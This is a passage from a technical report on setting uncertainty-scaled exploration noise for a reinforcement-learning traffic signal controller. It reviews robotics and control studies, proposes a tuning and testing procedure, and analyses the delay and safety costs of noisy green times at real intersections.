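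With constant noise, larger scales went with wider coverage of the state space (a correlation of 0.56) but with worse learned performance (−0.31). The tasks differed greatly:

| Task | Correlation of noise scale with learned performance | Best scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | +0.58 | 1.7 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | +0.27 | 0.5 |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −0.56 | 0.1 |
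| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | −0.81 | 0.1 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | −0.87 | 0.1 |

More noise helped in Mountain Car, where the controller has to build up momentum before it can reach the goal. It hurt the walking and hopping robots most, because they fall over when an action is too far off. A signal controller is probably more like the walking robots than Mountain Car, since it receives a reward at every decision and large errors can cause spillback, which is slow to clear.

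The scales refer to actions between −1 and 1. If this range represents greens of 15 to 60 seconds, a scale of 0.1 is 2.25 seconds and 0.5 is about 11 seconds. Even the smallest scale was larger than the half-second to one second suggested by the queue example. Hollenstein and colleagues found that results at 0.1 varied widely between runs, and they suggest a default between 0.1 and 0.9. That default is for simulation, where a bad action harms nobody. They measured learned performance with the noise switched off, so the correlation of −0.31 leaves out the direct harm from noisy actions. Rewards collected with the noise on correlated more strongly with scale, at −0.55. On a street, drivers would experience the noisy actions during training, which is a reason to choose a smaller scale than the table suggests.

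Reducing the noise to zero during training generally helped. Both declining schedules, one linear and one S-shaped, beat constant noise on four of the six tasks and made results more consistent on four. Constant noise beat them on one task and never gave more consistent results. The correlation between scale and learned performance weakened from −0.31 to −0.12 when all schedules were included, so a declining schedule also makes a poor choice of scale less harmful.

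The scale still mattered more than the schedule, accounting for 66 per cent of the variation in performance on Hopper and 61 per cent on Walker2D, while the schedule accounted for at most 5 per cent on any task. For a controller with uncertainty-scaled noise, this suggests finding the right order of magnitude for β before refining how it changes over time.

None of these runs scaled the noise by uncertainty. Their algorithms also reuse old data, unlike PPO, so their best noise levels may not carry over to STREAM-RL.

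### Independent and correlated noise

Hollenstein and colleagues compared independent Gaussian noise with a form of correlated noise called Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise. A simple version for green times is

ηₜ = ρηₜ₋₁ + s√(1 − ρ²)·ξₜ

where ξₜ is a standard normal draw and ρ is the correlation between one cycle and the next. The standard deviation is s for every ρ. With 8 seconds of noise and a ρ of 0.7, the total change in green time over ten cycles has a standard deviation of 52 seconds, compared with 25 for independent noise and 80 for a perturbation that stays the same throughout.

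Neither correlated nor independent noise was better overall. Correlated noise covered more of the state space, because successive perturbations did not cancel out, while independent noise led to better rewards during training. Learned performance was better with correlated noise on Mountain Car and Hopper, and with independent noise on Reacher. In one test on Mountain Car, driving the car with noise alone, without any learning, produced almost the same reward for both types, but the algorithms then learned the task only with correlated noise.

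In the linear queue model, noise with a standard deviation of s adds s² to the cost per cycle, whatever its correlation ρ. The controller learns slightly less about b from correlated noise, because the perturbations become partly correlated with the queue. But correlated noise helps the controller learn about slow effects that the linear model leaves out, such as spillback. Because the model also leaves out the harm from spillback, correlated noise needs a smaller s wherever a queue could reach the next intersection.

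The degree of correlation must suit the time between decisions. With the settings that Hollenstein and colleagues took from a popular software library, the correlation between perturbations takes about 670 steps to fall to 37 per cent. A simulated robot can complete that many steps quickly, but a signal with 90-second cycles needs almost 17 hours, so one approach could receive too little green for most of a day. With a ρ of 0.7 per cycle, the correlation falls to 37 per cent after about three cycles, or four minutes.

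### Adapting the coefficient during training

The third option, besides a constant β and a schedule, is to adjust β to the data. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) does this for a controller of local electricity networks. Zhang tested the controller on simulated networks with generators, batteries and solar panels.

Zhang's coefficient does not set the size of the noise. At each training step, the program generates a number of candidate actions by making limited random changes to the policy's action. For each candidate, an ensemble estimates the future return and the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate. The program then carries out the candidate with the highest value of

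expected return + α · uncertainty

so a larger α gives more preference to unfamiliar actions. The program keeps running averages of both quantities and adjusts α until the uncertainty bonus is a chosen fraction f of the size of the return:

α = f · (average size of return) / (average uncertainty)

The fraction f shrinks as training continues. If returns average 200, uncertainty averages 5 and f is 10 per cent, then α is 0.1 × 200 / 5 = 4 and a typical bonus is 4 × 5 = 20. If recalibration doubles all the uncertainties, α falls to 2 and the typical bonus stays at 20. Setting α this way solves the problem of units that makes β hard to transfer between systems.

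The tests used values of α from a sweep on the larger of two networks, where each action consists of 286 numbers. Zhang first searched a reduced set of actions, then varied one setting at a time on the full problem. A value of 0.3 gave the best balance between reward and constraint costs; smaller values explored too little and larger ones slowed learning. Since α changes during training, 0.3 is presumably a starting value or the target fraction, and it does not translate directly into a value for β.

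Zhang's method visited more distinct operating conditions than fixed Gaussian noise did, and a larger share of them stayed within the network's limits. Uncertainty may not explain all of the improvement, because the method also compares the candidates' expected returns, whereas Gaussian noise perturbs the action without considering expected return.

For noise on green times, a comparable rule would set

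β = (target noise) / (running average of σ̄)

If β is adjusted to keep the average perturbation at a target of 1 second, σ̄ determines only how the noise is distributed. If σ̄ quadruples at one of 16 intersections, the noise there rises to 4 seconds at first and settles at about 3.4 seconds once the average has adjusted. If snow quadruples σ̄ at all 16, the noise also rises to 4 seconds but then returns to 1, even though the controller has not learned how traffic behaves in snow. The same adjustment keeps the noise from shrinking as the models improve and σ̄ falls. A compromise is to calculate the average σ̄ on familiar traffic, use it to set a fixed β, and recalculate β only when the models or their calibration change.

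Zhang's use of the size of the return to set α has another weakness. Adding 100 to every reward would change α, even though it changes no decision in an ongoing control problem. The difference in expected return between good and mediocre actions would be a more meaningful reference for α.

After training, Zhang uses uncertainty to limit risk rather than to encourage exploration. When uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a conventional optimisation program takes over from the learned policy. With one of the stricter thresholds, the program took over in 76 per cent of the held-out episodes and removed 94 per cent of the excess constraint cost in the critical cases. A signal controller that learns in operation has to explore and limit risk at the same time, because high uncertainty makes a small experiment more informative and a large one more dangerous.

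### A procedure for tuning the coefficient

These results suggest estimating β from the harm that noise and error cause, then testing a wide range of values. The procedure requires a simulator, an ensemble of world models and an existing policy that keeps queues under control.

1. **Check what σ̄ measures.** Use the ensemble's disagreement about the effect of a longer or shorter green. Continue training the models on familiar traffic that includes some perturbed greens. If σ̄ does not fall, it mostly reflects random variation or an error in the models, and a constant β will keep producing noise.

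2. **Measure the cost of noise.** Run the policy in the simulator with 1, 2 and 4 seconds of noise and record the increase in average cost. If each doubling makes the increase about four times as large, dividing it by the squared noise gives c₂. A much steeper rise means that the noise is already causing effects such as spillback, and only the smaller values are usable. Busy and quiet periods may need separate estimates.

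3. **Measure the cost of error.** Treat one world model as if it were the real traffic and optimise a policy on the other models. Compare its cost with that of a policy optimised on the first model. Repeat this for each model in turn and divide the average difference by σ̄² to obtain c₁.

4. **Test a wide range.** Start from β = √(c₁/c₂), and also try a quarter of that value and four times that value, with several training runs each. Count the cost during training as well as the performance of the final policy. Include fixed noise with the same average squared size, since a gain over no noise at all would not show that scaling by uncertainty helps.

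5. **Start low on the street.** A quarter of the best β roughly doubles the theoretical regret, but it also cuts the first perturbations to a quarter of their size. That is a reasonable price while the costs are known only from a simulator. Raise β only if the recorded greens fail to reduce σ̄ and the measured cost of the noise agrees with the simulation. Hard limits on the greens are still necessary at any β.

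6. **Stop when the remaining time is too short.** Compare the expected life of the timing plan or detour with c₂σ_w²/(c₁σ̄⁴). Below that threshold, set β to zero for that intersection. Resume exploration if σ̄ rises again, and recalculate β whenever a new calibration changes the scale of σ̄.

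## Experiments comparing scaled noise with fixed noise

Chandra and colleagues did not compare their rule with fixed noise, and no other traffic study appears to have compared scaled with fixed noise. Recent signal controllers explore in other ways or use uncertainty for another purpose. In *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026), the share of random actions falls from 100 to 10 per cent on a schedule, regardless of the controller's uncertainty. *OracleTSC* (2026) penalises a language model for uncertain signal decisions during training but does not add noise in response.

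The closest tests, all from 2026, come from robotics and from planning problems such as running power plants.

### Noise that depends on novelty and competence

Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, trained a robot policy with 450 million parameters on seven simulated household tasks at once. The policy receives camera images and a written instruction. It had already learned the tasks from demonstrations, and they trained it further with PPO for 200 rounds. The policy produces an action by refining random numbers in ten steps and adds exploration noise at each step, whereas equation 82 adds the noise to the finished action.

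The experiments compared three ways of setting the standard deviation of the exploration noise: fixing it at 0.25, training a small network to choose it between 0.10 and 0.24, and having a controller pick one of four levels at every step.

The controller measures novelty with random network distillation. One network has random weights that never change, and a second network learns to imitate its output in the states the robot encounters. The imitation error is small in familiar states and large in unfamiliar ones. A state counts as novel if the error is more than 1.28 standard deviations above its recent average, which would be true of about a tenth of states if the errors were normally distributed.

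Competence counts as low when the policy's expected future reward is unusually small or when five separately trained estimates of that reward differ by an unusually large amount.

| State | Competence | Noise level |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Low | 0.42 |
| Familiar | Low | 0.36 |
| Novel | High | 0.30 |
| Familiar | High | 0.12 |

Competence depends only partly on uncertainty. A robot that is certain to fail also has low competence, so it gets more noise even when nothing about its situation is uncertain. The largest change in the table is the cut to 0.12 in states that the policy knows and handles well.

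Each method had three training runs. A task counts as collapsed if its success rate over the last five evaluations was less than half that of the starting policy. All policies ran with noise of 0.25 during evaluation.

| Noise | Success rate in each run | Collapsed tasks out of 7 | Average noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 0.59, 0.56, 0.59 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.24 (two runs) |
| Fixed | 0.32, 0.47, 0.51 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
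| Learned | 0.32, 0.17, 0.26 | 4, 6, 5 | 0.23 (partial log) |

The average noise levels are similar, so the controller protected the tasks by redistributing the noise, not simply by exploring less. Noise averaged about 0.28 on the three tasks that the starting policy was worst at and about 0.18 on the three it was best at, although the controller had no information about which task a robot was doing.

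Yardımcı and Çoğurcu also tried lower fixed levels. A level of 0.18 gave a success rate of 0.50 and one collapsed task. In one run, a level of 0.15 came close to the controller, with a success rate of 0.56 and no collapsed tasks. In a second run, the same level gave 0.46 and two collapsed tasks, no better than a level of 0.25 with the same random seed.

Three runs per method are weak evidence. At least one task collapsed in two of the three runs with fixed noise and in none of the three with the controller. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.40 for this split, and three against none would still give p = 0.10. If the same proportions held over nine runs per method, six against none, p would be 0.009. A further controller run, scored on different hardware, lost one task.

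After the extra training, all three methods had lower success rates than the starting policy's 0.65. The experiment therefore compares how well they limit the damage from continued training, which would be useful for a signal controller that already works well. It does not show whether scaled noise gathers more informative data.

The protection also had limits. The main runs stored the policy's weights in a low-precision format that rounds away many small updates. A pilot with one run per method used higher precision, so more of each update took effect. In that pilot, the controller lost three of the seven tasks and fixed noise lost all seven.

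On eight other tasks, including controlling simulated walking robots, the controller had no reliable advantage. It did worse than fixed noise on two tasks, and on five the results were too close to tell apart. On the eighth, it did better under the original criterion but not under a stricter one that Yardımcı and Çoğurcu defined after seeing the results. Each policy in these tests learned a single task, so the controller could not move noise from one task to another.

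A road network is more like the seven-task experiment, because noise can be redistributed between intersections. But equation 82 uses a single σ̄, so it can only redistribute noise over time.

### Noise that depends on a policy's predicted spread

Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*, tested a rule that looks much more like equation 82:

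a = f(o) + α · σ(o) · ε

f(o) is the action that the policy predicts from the observation o, and the multiplier α plays the role of β. The policy learned from demonstrations and also predicts σ(o), the typical distance between its action and the demonstrated one. It learns σ(o) from a likelihood loss, much as STREAM-RL's forecaster does, but with a distribution that makes large errors more likely. σ(o) therefore mainly measures how much the demonstrations vary around the prediction, rather than how little data the policy was trained on.

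The test used Tool-Hang, a simulated task in which a robot assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues added fixed-scale noise, matched to runs without noise. The robot made eight attempts from each of 100 starting states. The table gives pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Multiplier α | Scaled noise | Fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 79.4% | 78.9% |
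| 0.25 | 78.6% | 76.9% |
| 0.5 | 78.1% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 75.9% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 67.1% | 54.9% |

Without noise, the policy succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts. Fixed noise was slightly better at a multiplier of 1, but with 800 attempts per condition, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points. The 12-point gap at a multiplier of 2 is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

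Zhou and colleagues also report pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. It was 100 per cent for both types of noise at every multiplier. Some noise therefore appears to help the robot find solutions from starting states where the unperturbed policy fails. Even the smallest fixed noise reached 100 per cent, so scaling the noise did not improve pass@8. The policy did not learn from its attempts, so the test does not measure which type of noise produces better training data.

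The advantage at a multiplier of 2 probably arises because demonstrators are most consistent when a movement must be precise, such as inserting one part into another. σ(o) is then small, so scaled noise barely disturbs these movements.

In traffic, the relationship may be reversed, because a forecaster's σ tends to be largest in heavy traffic, when perturbations probably do the most harm.

### Noise that depends on the effect of an action

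The amount of noise can also depend on how strongly an action affects the reward. Aroosh and Taitler (2026), in *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration*, used this approach to train policies inside a known model of the system. Each training step has two simulated runs. The first has no noise and measures how much the total reward R would change with a small change in the action at each time t:

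gₜ = ‖∂R/∂aₜ‖

The program divides these sensitivities by their 95th percentile and caps the result at 1. From this relative sensitivity ĝₜ it calculates the noise level,

σₜ = σ_max · (1 − (1 − ĝₜ)^p)

where σ_max was usually between 9 and 11 and p determines the shape of the curve. With p = 1 and σ_max = 10, an action with half the reference sensitivity gets noise with a standard deviation of 5. The second run uses this noise, and the program updates the policy from it.

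The noise helps the program deal with abrupt steps in the reward; it is not needed to collect data, because the model is already known. For example, a generator that switches on only above a minimum output does not respond to a small increase below that threshold. The gradient there does not show that a larger increase would help, but random changes will sometimes cross the threshold. The scaling rule partly counteracts this benefit, because it adds little noise to an action with no measurable effect.

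Aroosh and Taitler compared the method with constant noise levels of 1 and 3 on six problems, with 20 runs each. The table gives average total rewards in thousands, where higher is better.

| Problem | Better of the two constant levels | Scaled by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Heating, 10 zones | −1,556 | −1,371 |
| Heating, 20 zones | −5,799 | −2,087 |
| Power plants, 7 generators | −4.6 | 10.1 |
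| Power plants, 11 generators | 16.3 | 16.9 |
| Water supply, 15 reservoirs | −248 | −247 |
| Water supply, 30 reservoirs | −1,116 | −816 |

Scaled noise had the best average on every problem, but it could use levels of around 10, while the constant versions never went above 3. Some of the largest gains may only show that those problems needed more noise. With 11 generators, the scaled noise settled near 1, so the constant level of 1 is a fairly close match. The gain over that level was 0.5 and the standard deviation between runs was 3 to 4, so the gain could easily be chance.

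Using the same rule on a street would be risky, because it makes the largest changes to the green times that affect traffic most. It could help a controller find better timings inside a world model, where these changes don't affect drivers.

### Checking the signals before using them

Yardımcı (2026), in *Venture*, describes a successor to the novelty-and-competence controller that also measures how much the policy's actions differ when it samples several for the same observation. The new controller multiplies a base noise level by a factor that varies gradually between 0.4 and 1.4. The factor is 0.4 when the state is familiar, the policy is competent and its sampled actions agree. It rises to 1.4 when the state is new, competence is low and the actions differ widely.

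Yardımcı plans to compare five versions with three runs each, but has not yet run any with scaled noise. The first results compare one run of fixed noise with an added reward for reaching novel states and one run without it. On 65 tasks that the starting policy had never solved, the robot succeeded in 3 of 1,156 training attempts with the reward and 5 of 1,106 without it. On ten tasks left out of training, the final policy succeeded in 75 of 100 attempts with the reward and 66 without it, compared with 74 for the starting policy. The difference between the two runs could be chance (p = 0.12).

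Yardımcı's checks of the signals are more useful for designing a noise rule. The novelty signal was higher for an attempt at an unsolved task than for an attempt at a solved one 82 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But this depended on where in the policy's network the signal came from. A signal from the last stage of generating an action did no better than chance on the main pool of 90 tasks. The earlier controller took its novelty signal from a similar stage of a different model, so novelty may have contributed little to its results.

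The competence signal was also uninformative in familiar states where the sampled actions agreed. In these states, the robot succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts whether its estimated competence was high or low. A rule that reduces noise only when estimated competence is high would have treated the two groups differently even though they succeeded equally often.

A traffic engineer can make a similar check with recorded data before adding any noise. If σ̄ is meant to show where experiments are useful, it should be higher where the world models predict the effect of a longer or shorter green less accurately. If σ̄ is no higher there, the engineer has little reason to scale the noise by it.

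### A fair test in a traffic simulator

Yardımcı and Çoğurcu kept average noise roughly equal at a given setting, as did Zhou and colleagues, so their results are mainly about how to distribute noise, not how much to use. However, the novelty-and-competence controller varied its noise both between states and during training, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two kinds of variation.

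STREAM-RL's simulated grid of 16 intersections would be a suitable place to test equation 82. Every version of the controller should have the same state, reward and safety filter, including the forecast uncertainties in the state. Only the noise should differ. Comparing equation 82 with each of the following versions would answer a different question:

| Alternative noise | Question |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Does varying the noise help at all? |
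| The same levels as equation 82, in random order | Does it matter when the noise is large? |
| Levels that depend only on the time and day | Does the forecast add anything to a timetable? |
| A separate σ for each intersection | Does it matter where the noise is large? |
| World models' disagreement about the effect of green time | Is epistemic uncertainty a better guide? |

Shuffling the scaled noise into random order tests the rule most directly, because it keeps the same mixture of small and large perturbations and removes only their connection to uncertainty. The comparison with noise set by a timetable matters because forecasts are regularly less certain at rush hour, so a controller could get the same result by varying the noise with the time of day.

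The average squared noise should be equal in all versions, because the harm from small perturbations grows roughly with their square. For fixed noise, the matching standard deviation is

s = β · √(average of σ̄²)

Suppose the rule gives the noise a standard deviation of 2 seconds in 90 per cent of decisions and 8 seconds in the rest. The average standard deviation is 2.6 seconds, but fixed noise would need a standard deviation of 3.2 seconds to match the rule's average squared noise. A controller with fixed noise of 2.6 seconds would have about a third less squared noise than the rule, and might do better for that reason alone.

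The robot experiments could have the same problem. If the novelty-and-competence controller had spent half its steps at 0.12 and half at 0.36, its noise would have averaged 0.24, slightly below the fixed level of 0.25, but its average squared noise would have been 15 per cent higher than with fixed noise. In Venture, the factor would average 0.9 if all eight combinations of signals were equally common, so the planned comparison with fixed noise could also confound the amount of noise with its distribution.

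Noise levels should be matched using the changes that reach the signals, after green-time limits and the safety filter. The match also has to be updated during training, because each policy creates different traffic and therefore different values of σ̄. One way is to train with equation 82 first, record its average squared noise at each stage of training, and give the other versions the same amount at that stage.

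Even with equal noise, the policy updates differ, because PPO's gradients are larger where the noise is small. A separate test should therefore examine the data each version collects. After training, a new set of world models can be trained on each version's records, then used to predict the effects of greens a few seconds longer and shorter than usual in traffic the models have not seen. If equation 82 gathers more informative data, the models trained on that data should make smaller errors.

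The test should record rewards and constraint violations both during training and afterwards, with the noise off.

The test traffic should include detours and incidents that did not occur in training. According to *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025), controllers trained with incidents can adapt too closely to those incidents and then cope poorly with new ones, which testing only on familiar incidents would not reveal. A single intersection with recorded traffic, such as those in Hangzhou and Cologne that *OracleTSC* uses, would be an easier place to start, but could not show whether moving noise between intersections helps.

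With more runs, the test can detect smaller effects. The confidence interval that Chandra and colleagues report for ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 in final reward between runs. Ten runs per version would then usually be enough to detect a difference of 3 points, roughly what STREAM-RL lost when its state contained no forecast uncertainty. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 90 runs per version.

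Each run took eight hours on one high-end graphics processor. Ten runs each of equation 82 and the five alternatives would take 480 hours, or 20 days on a single processor. Testing for a 1-point difference would take 60 days, even if only equation 82 and fixed noise were compared.

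## What large perturbations do at an intersection

Exploration noise can make a green too short or too long, but the conflict monitor should keep it from giving two crossing streams a green at the same time. The remaining harm is mostly delay. Drivers and pedestrians wait longer, queues can block the intersection behind them, and ambulances can get stuck in those queues. Noise might also cause more rear-end crashes or red-light running, but there is little evidence either way.

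### What STREAM-RL counts as safe

Chandra and colleagues call an episode safe if the controller breaks none of three constraints:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Expected queue, averaged over the intersections | At most 50 vehicles |
| Expected longest wait at any intersection | At most 120 seconds |
| Expected throughput, averaged over the intersections | At least 80 per cent of a baseline |

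These limits concern traffic flow, not crash risk. In the simulated grid, an ordinary fixed-time plan broke at least one limit in 42 per cent of episodes, compared with 5 per cent for STREAM-RL. The fixed plan is therefore inefficient, but not necessarily more likely to cause collisions.

Because the limits apply to averages, they allow serious local problems. If fifteen intersections have queues of 30 vehicles and one has a queue of 350, the average queue is 50 vehicles. If the longest wait is 100 seconds nine times out of ten and 300 seconds otherwise, its expected value is 120 seconds.

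The throughput limit is looser than it looks. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour reach each intersection and the baseline equals this arriving traffic. A controller that served only 80 per cent of them would add 200 vehicles an hour to each queue, so even from empty roads, the average queue would reach its limit of 50 within 15 minutes.

The published results also include little information about how bad the violations were. For every controller, the average number of violations per episode matches the share of episodes with a violation (0.42 and 42 per cent for fixed timing, 0.31 and 31 per cent for PPO). The count apparently stops at one per episode, so a wait of 121 seconds would count the same as a wait of ten minutes.

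### Crashes, pedestrians and emergency vehicles

Crashes are too rare to compare signal timings quickly, so researchers count near misses instead. A common measure is the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed:

TTC = d / (v_F − v_L)

d is the gap between the two vehicles, v_F the follower's speed and v_L the leader's speed. With a gap of 12 metres and speeds of 12 and 7 metres per second, the result is 2.4 seconds. *Adaptive traffic signal safety and efficiency improvement* (2024) counts anything under 3 seconds as a conflict, and links rear-end conflicts to the abrupt braking and accelerating that signal changes cause. *Exploring the impact of traffic signal control and connected and automated vehicles* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.5 seconds for automated vehicles, so it would not count the same encounter. Conflict totals from different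 studies are therefore hard to compare.

No study appears to have compared conflicts or red-light running at different levels of exploration noise. The effect may be modest, because with a fixed cycle length, noise changes when a green ends but not how many greens end per hour, and drivers at actuated signals already encounter greens of varying length. But longer queues give drivers more occasions to brake hard. Simulators are a weak test of red-light running because in many of them, including the one in the Kuwait study, every driver obeys the signals.

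In *SafeLight*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2022) wrote that research on learned traffic signals had focused on delay and neglected unsafe conditions. They built road safety standards into a learned controller, which significantly reduced simulated collisions while also improving traffic flow. Their result suggests that a controller's choices can affect crashes, but does not isolate the effect of exploration noise.

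Poudel, Wang and colleagues note in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* that most learned controllers optimise for vehicles and leave out pedestrians' needs and safety. Noise lengthens some waits to cross, and it can also shorten the green for people who cross alongside the moving traffic. At the usual US design walking speed of 3.5 feet per second, crossing a 70-foot road takes 20 seconds, on top of about 7 seconds of walk signal. The 15-second minimum green in earlier examples would therefore be too short whenever someone is crossing, and the controller would need a higher minimum for those cycles.

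The closest evidence on emergency vehicles comes from an extreme case, a controller that chose phases at random. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network in which 5 per cent of the traffic was emergency vehicles. They waited 97 seconds on average under the random controller and 22 seconds under MaxPressure, a simple rule that serves the direction with the greatest build-up of traffic. Adding a few seconds of noise to a sensible green time is far milder, so the harm should be much smaller. Many cities also let an approaching ambulance trigger a green, which overrides any exploration but does not remove the queue in front of it.

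### How often a green is too short

In the running example, the planned green is 30 seconds. Suppose the approach needs 22 seconds to serve the vehicles that arrive in each cycle. The noise makes the green too short when it subtracts more than 8 seconds, and the chance of that depends on β and σ̄:

| Exploration coefficient | Familiar morning (σ̄ = 0.2) | First morning of a detour (σ̄ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
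| β = 10 | 0.003% | 16% |
| β = 20 | 2.3% | 31% |

With 96 decisions a day and β at 10, a familiar approach would get too little green about once in eleven months. In the detour morning's conditions, this would happen about 15 times a day. If each decision set 16 such greens with independent noise, at least one would be too short in 94 per cent of decisions.

Doubling β raises the risk in familiar traffic from 0.003 to 2.3 per cent, or about two decisions a day, because 8 seconds is then two standard deviations instead of four. An engineer who tests β only on ordinary days could therefore see almost no harm at one value and regular harm at twice that value.

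### Why delay rises steeply near capacity

The effect of a short green depends on how quickly the approach can recover. If each lane discharges 0.5 vehicles per second and the approach needs 22 seconds of green per cycle, an 18-second green adds two vehicles per lane to the queue each cycle. Over the ten cycles between STREAM-RL's decisions, the queue grows by about 20 vehicles per lane. When the green returns to 30 seconds, each lane can discharge 15 vehicles per cycle while 11 arrive, so the extra queue clears in five cycles.

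If the approach needs 28 seconds of green instead of 22, the same 18-second green leaves 50 extra vehicles. The planned green then removes only one of them per cycle, so recovery takes 50 cycles, or 75 minutes. Traffic is only 27 per cent heavier, but the total extra waiting time rises roughly tenfold, from about 4 vehicle-hours per lane to about 38.

Random arrivals have a similar effect even without a large mistake. The next table gives the average number of vehicles per lane still waiting when a 30-second green ends. It assumes steady demand, random arrivals and new noise in every cycle, and it ignores the limits on green times.

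| Green needed | Capacity used | No noise | 2 s of noise | 8 s of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 73% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 26 s | 87% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 28 s | 93% | 5.1 | 5.5 | 12.1 |

Eight seconds of noise adds one vehicle to the queue when the approach uses 73 per cent of its capacity and seven when it uses 93 per cent. A lightly used approach recovers from a short green in the next cycle or two, but a busy one is often still recovering when the next short green comes. Two seconds of noise makes little difference in any row.

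If each perturbation lasts ten cycles, the average queue for 8 seconds of noise rises to about 6 vehicles in the first row and 65 in the last. A queue of 65 would take hours to develop, and rush hour would usually end before then.

*A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a detailed simulation of five intersections in Taoyuan, Taiwan. Under a fixed plan, the average delay rose from 59 seconds with about 1,800 vehicles an hour to 319 seconds with about 4,800, so 2.7 times the traffic led to 5.4 times the delay. At the higher volume, only about 4,000 vehicles an hour got through.

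### Uncertain forecasts in heavy traffic

Forecasts are likely to be worst during crashes, storms and sudden surges in demand, which also use up spare capacity. A crash blocks a lane, and in heavy rain drivers leave larger gaps, so fewer vehicles pass during each second of green. The rule in equation 82 would then add the most noise when the intersection takes longest to recover from a mistake. How closely uncertainty and congestion coincide would have to be measured. The headline accuracy figures for STREAM-RL's forecaster do not show this, because they cover whole datasets without separating out incidents.

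If the two do coincide, their effects compound. Suppose the detour raises the green the approach needs from 22 to 28 seconds:

| Situation | Noise | Chance of too little green | Average missing green per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar morning, 22 s needed | 2 s | 0.003% | almost none |
| Detour, 22 s needed | 8 s | 16% | 0.7 s |
| Detour, 28 s needed | 2 s | 16% | 0.2 s |
| Detour, 28 s needed | 8 s | 40% | 2.3 s |

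Compared with keeping the noise at 2 seconds, the rule makes the average missing green on the busy detour about 14 times as large.

One argument for the rule is that these are also the conditions the model has learned least about. A controller that experiments only in light traffic has to extrapolate to heavy traffic. This argument is strongest for disruptions that last or recur.

The case for exploration is much weaker for a crash that crews clear within an hour. By the payback formula from the queue example, the benefit of exploration would make up for the harm from its noise within an hour only if the model's estimate of the effect of a second of green were off by more than about 0.37, when the true effect is 0.5. The formula also uses the harm that noise does in ordinary traffic, and noise does more harm on a full road. What the controller learns could still help in later crashes if they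 affect traffic in a similar way.

A detour that lasts for weeks lets the controller choose when to experiment. At ten in the morning, the approach may have enough spare green to absorb an error of 8 seconds. Experiments then would show how the detoured traffic responds to green time, but little about spillback.

### How neighbouring signals spread or absorb an error

*Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Control with Adaptive Horizon* (Chen, Chen and Lin, 2019) points out that a green that is too short causes congestion on its own road, while one that is too long passes the congestion on to the road ahead. In the paper's model, the flow out of a road is proportional to its green time, and fixed shares of that flow enter each of the following roads, so either error can affect the next intersection.

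When a long queue is waiting, 8 extra seconds of green release four more vehicles per lane. If 80 per cent of them continue to the next signal, about three more vehicles arrive there in each cycle. That signal can clear them if it has room for four more vehicles per cycle, but if it has room for only one, its queue grows by about two vehicles per cycle, or 22 over 15 minutes.

A short green initially sends fewer vehicles to the next signal, so part of that signal's green goes unused. The vehicles held back arrive later as a larger group, which the next signal can clear if it has spare green when they arrive.

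Spillback removes this ability to recover. If each waiting vehicle takes up 7 metres, the 50 extra vehicles in the earlier example fill 350 metres of lane. On a grid with 300 metres between intersections, they would block the intersection behind them and hold up even drivers who were not heading for the congested approach. That intersection then loses capacity however long its greens are.

Neighbouring controllers can limit the damage if they detect the change and respond quickly. In the Taoyuan simulation, travel times were 4 to 5 per cent shorter when controllers observed traffic at adjacent intersections as well as their own. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) reports that an AI system now controls signals at 62 intersections in Beijing's Chaoyang district, where upstream signals release traffic in batches to avoid congesting the road ahead. STREAM-RL's controller observes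 the whole grid, but no signal can compensate for a neighbour's bad noise draw until the next 15-minute decision.

### What field trials say about exploration

Learned signal controllers on real streets explore in simulation before they are installed, and accounts of them do not appear to describe adding random noise to green lights in live traffic. For an early trial in Lemgo, Germany, the project manager Arthur Müller told DevStyler that the team had built a realistic simulation of the junction, added traffic volumes measured at rush hour, and trained the controller in that simulation. The controller reduced travel times on the street by around 10 per cent, according to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK*, which describes a follow-up project on connected junctions. ITS International's *Vivacity demos AI junction control* reports that the British company VivaCity also trains its controllers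 extensively in simulation before deployment.

Some deployed systems have little freedom to act on their own. Zou and colleagues' language model manages ten intersections in a large Chinese city, but they describe direct, fully online control as infeasible because of regulatory and safety mandates. The system forecasts the next day's traffic from 30 days of records, the model drafts a timing plan, and human experts approve it. The model adjusts signals in real time only during incidents, under expert supervision. Experts therefore oversee the model more closely in unusual conditions, whereas equation 82 would add more randomness.

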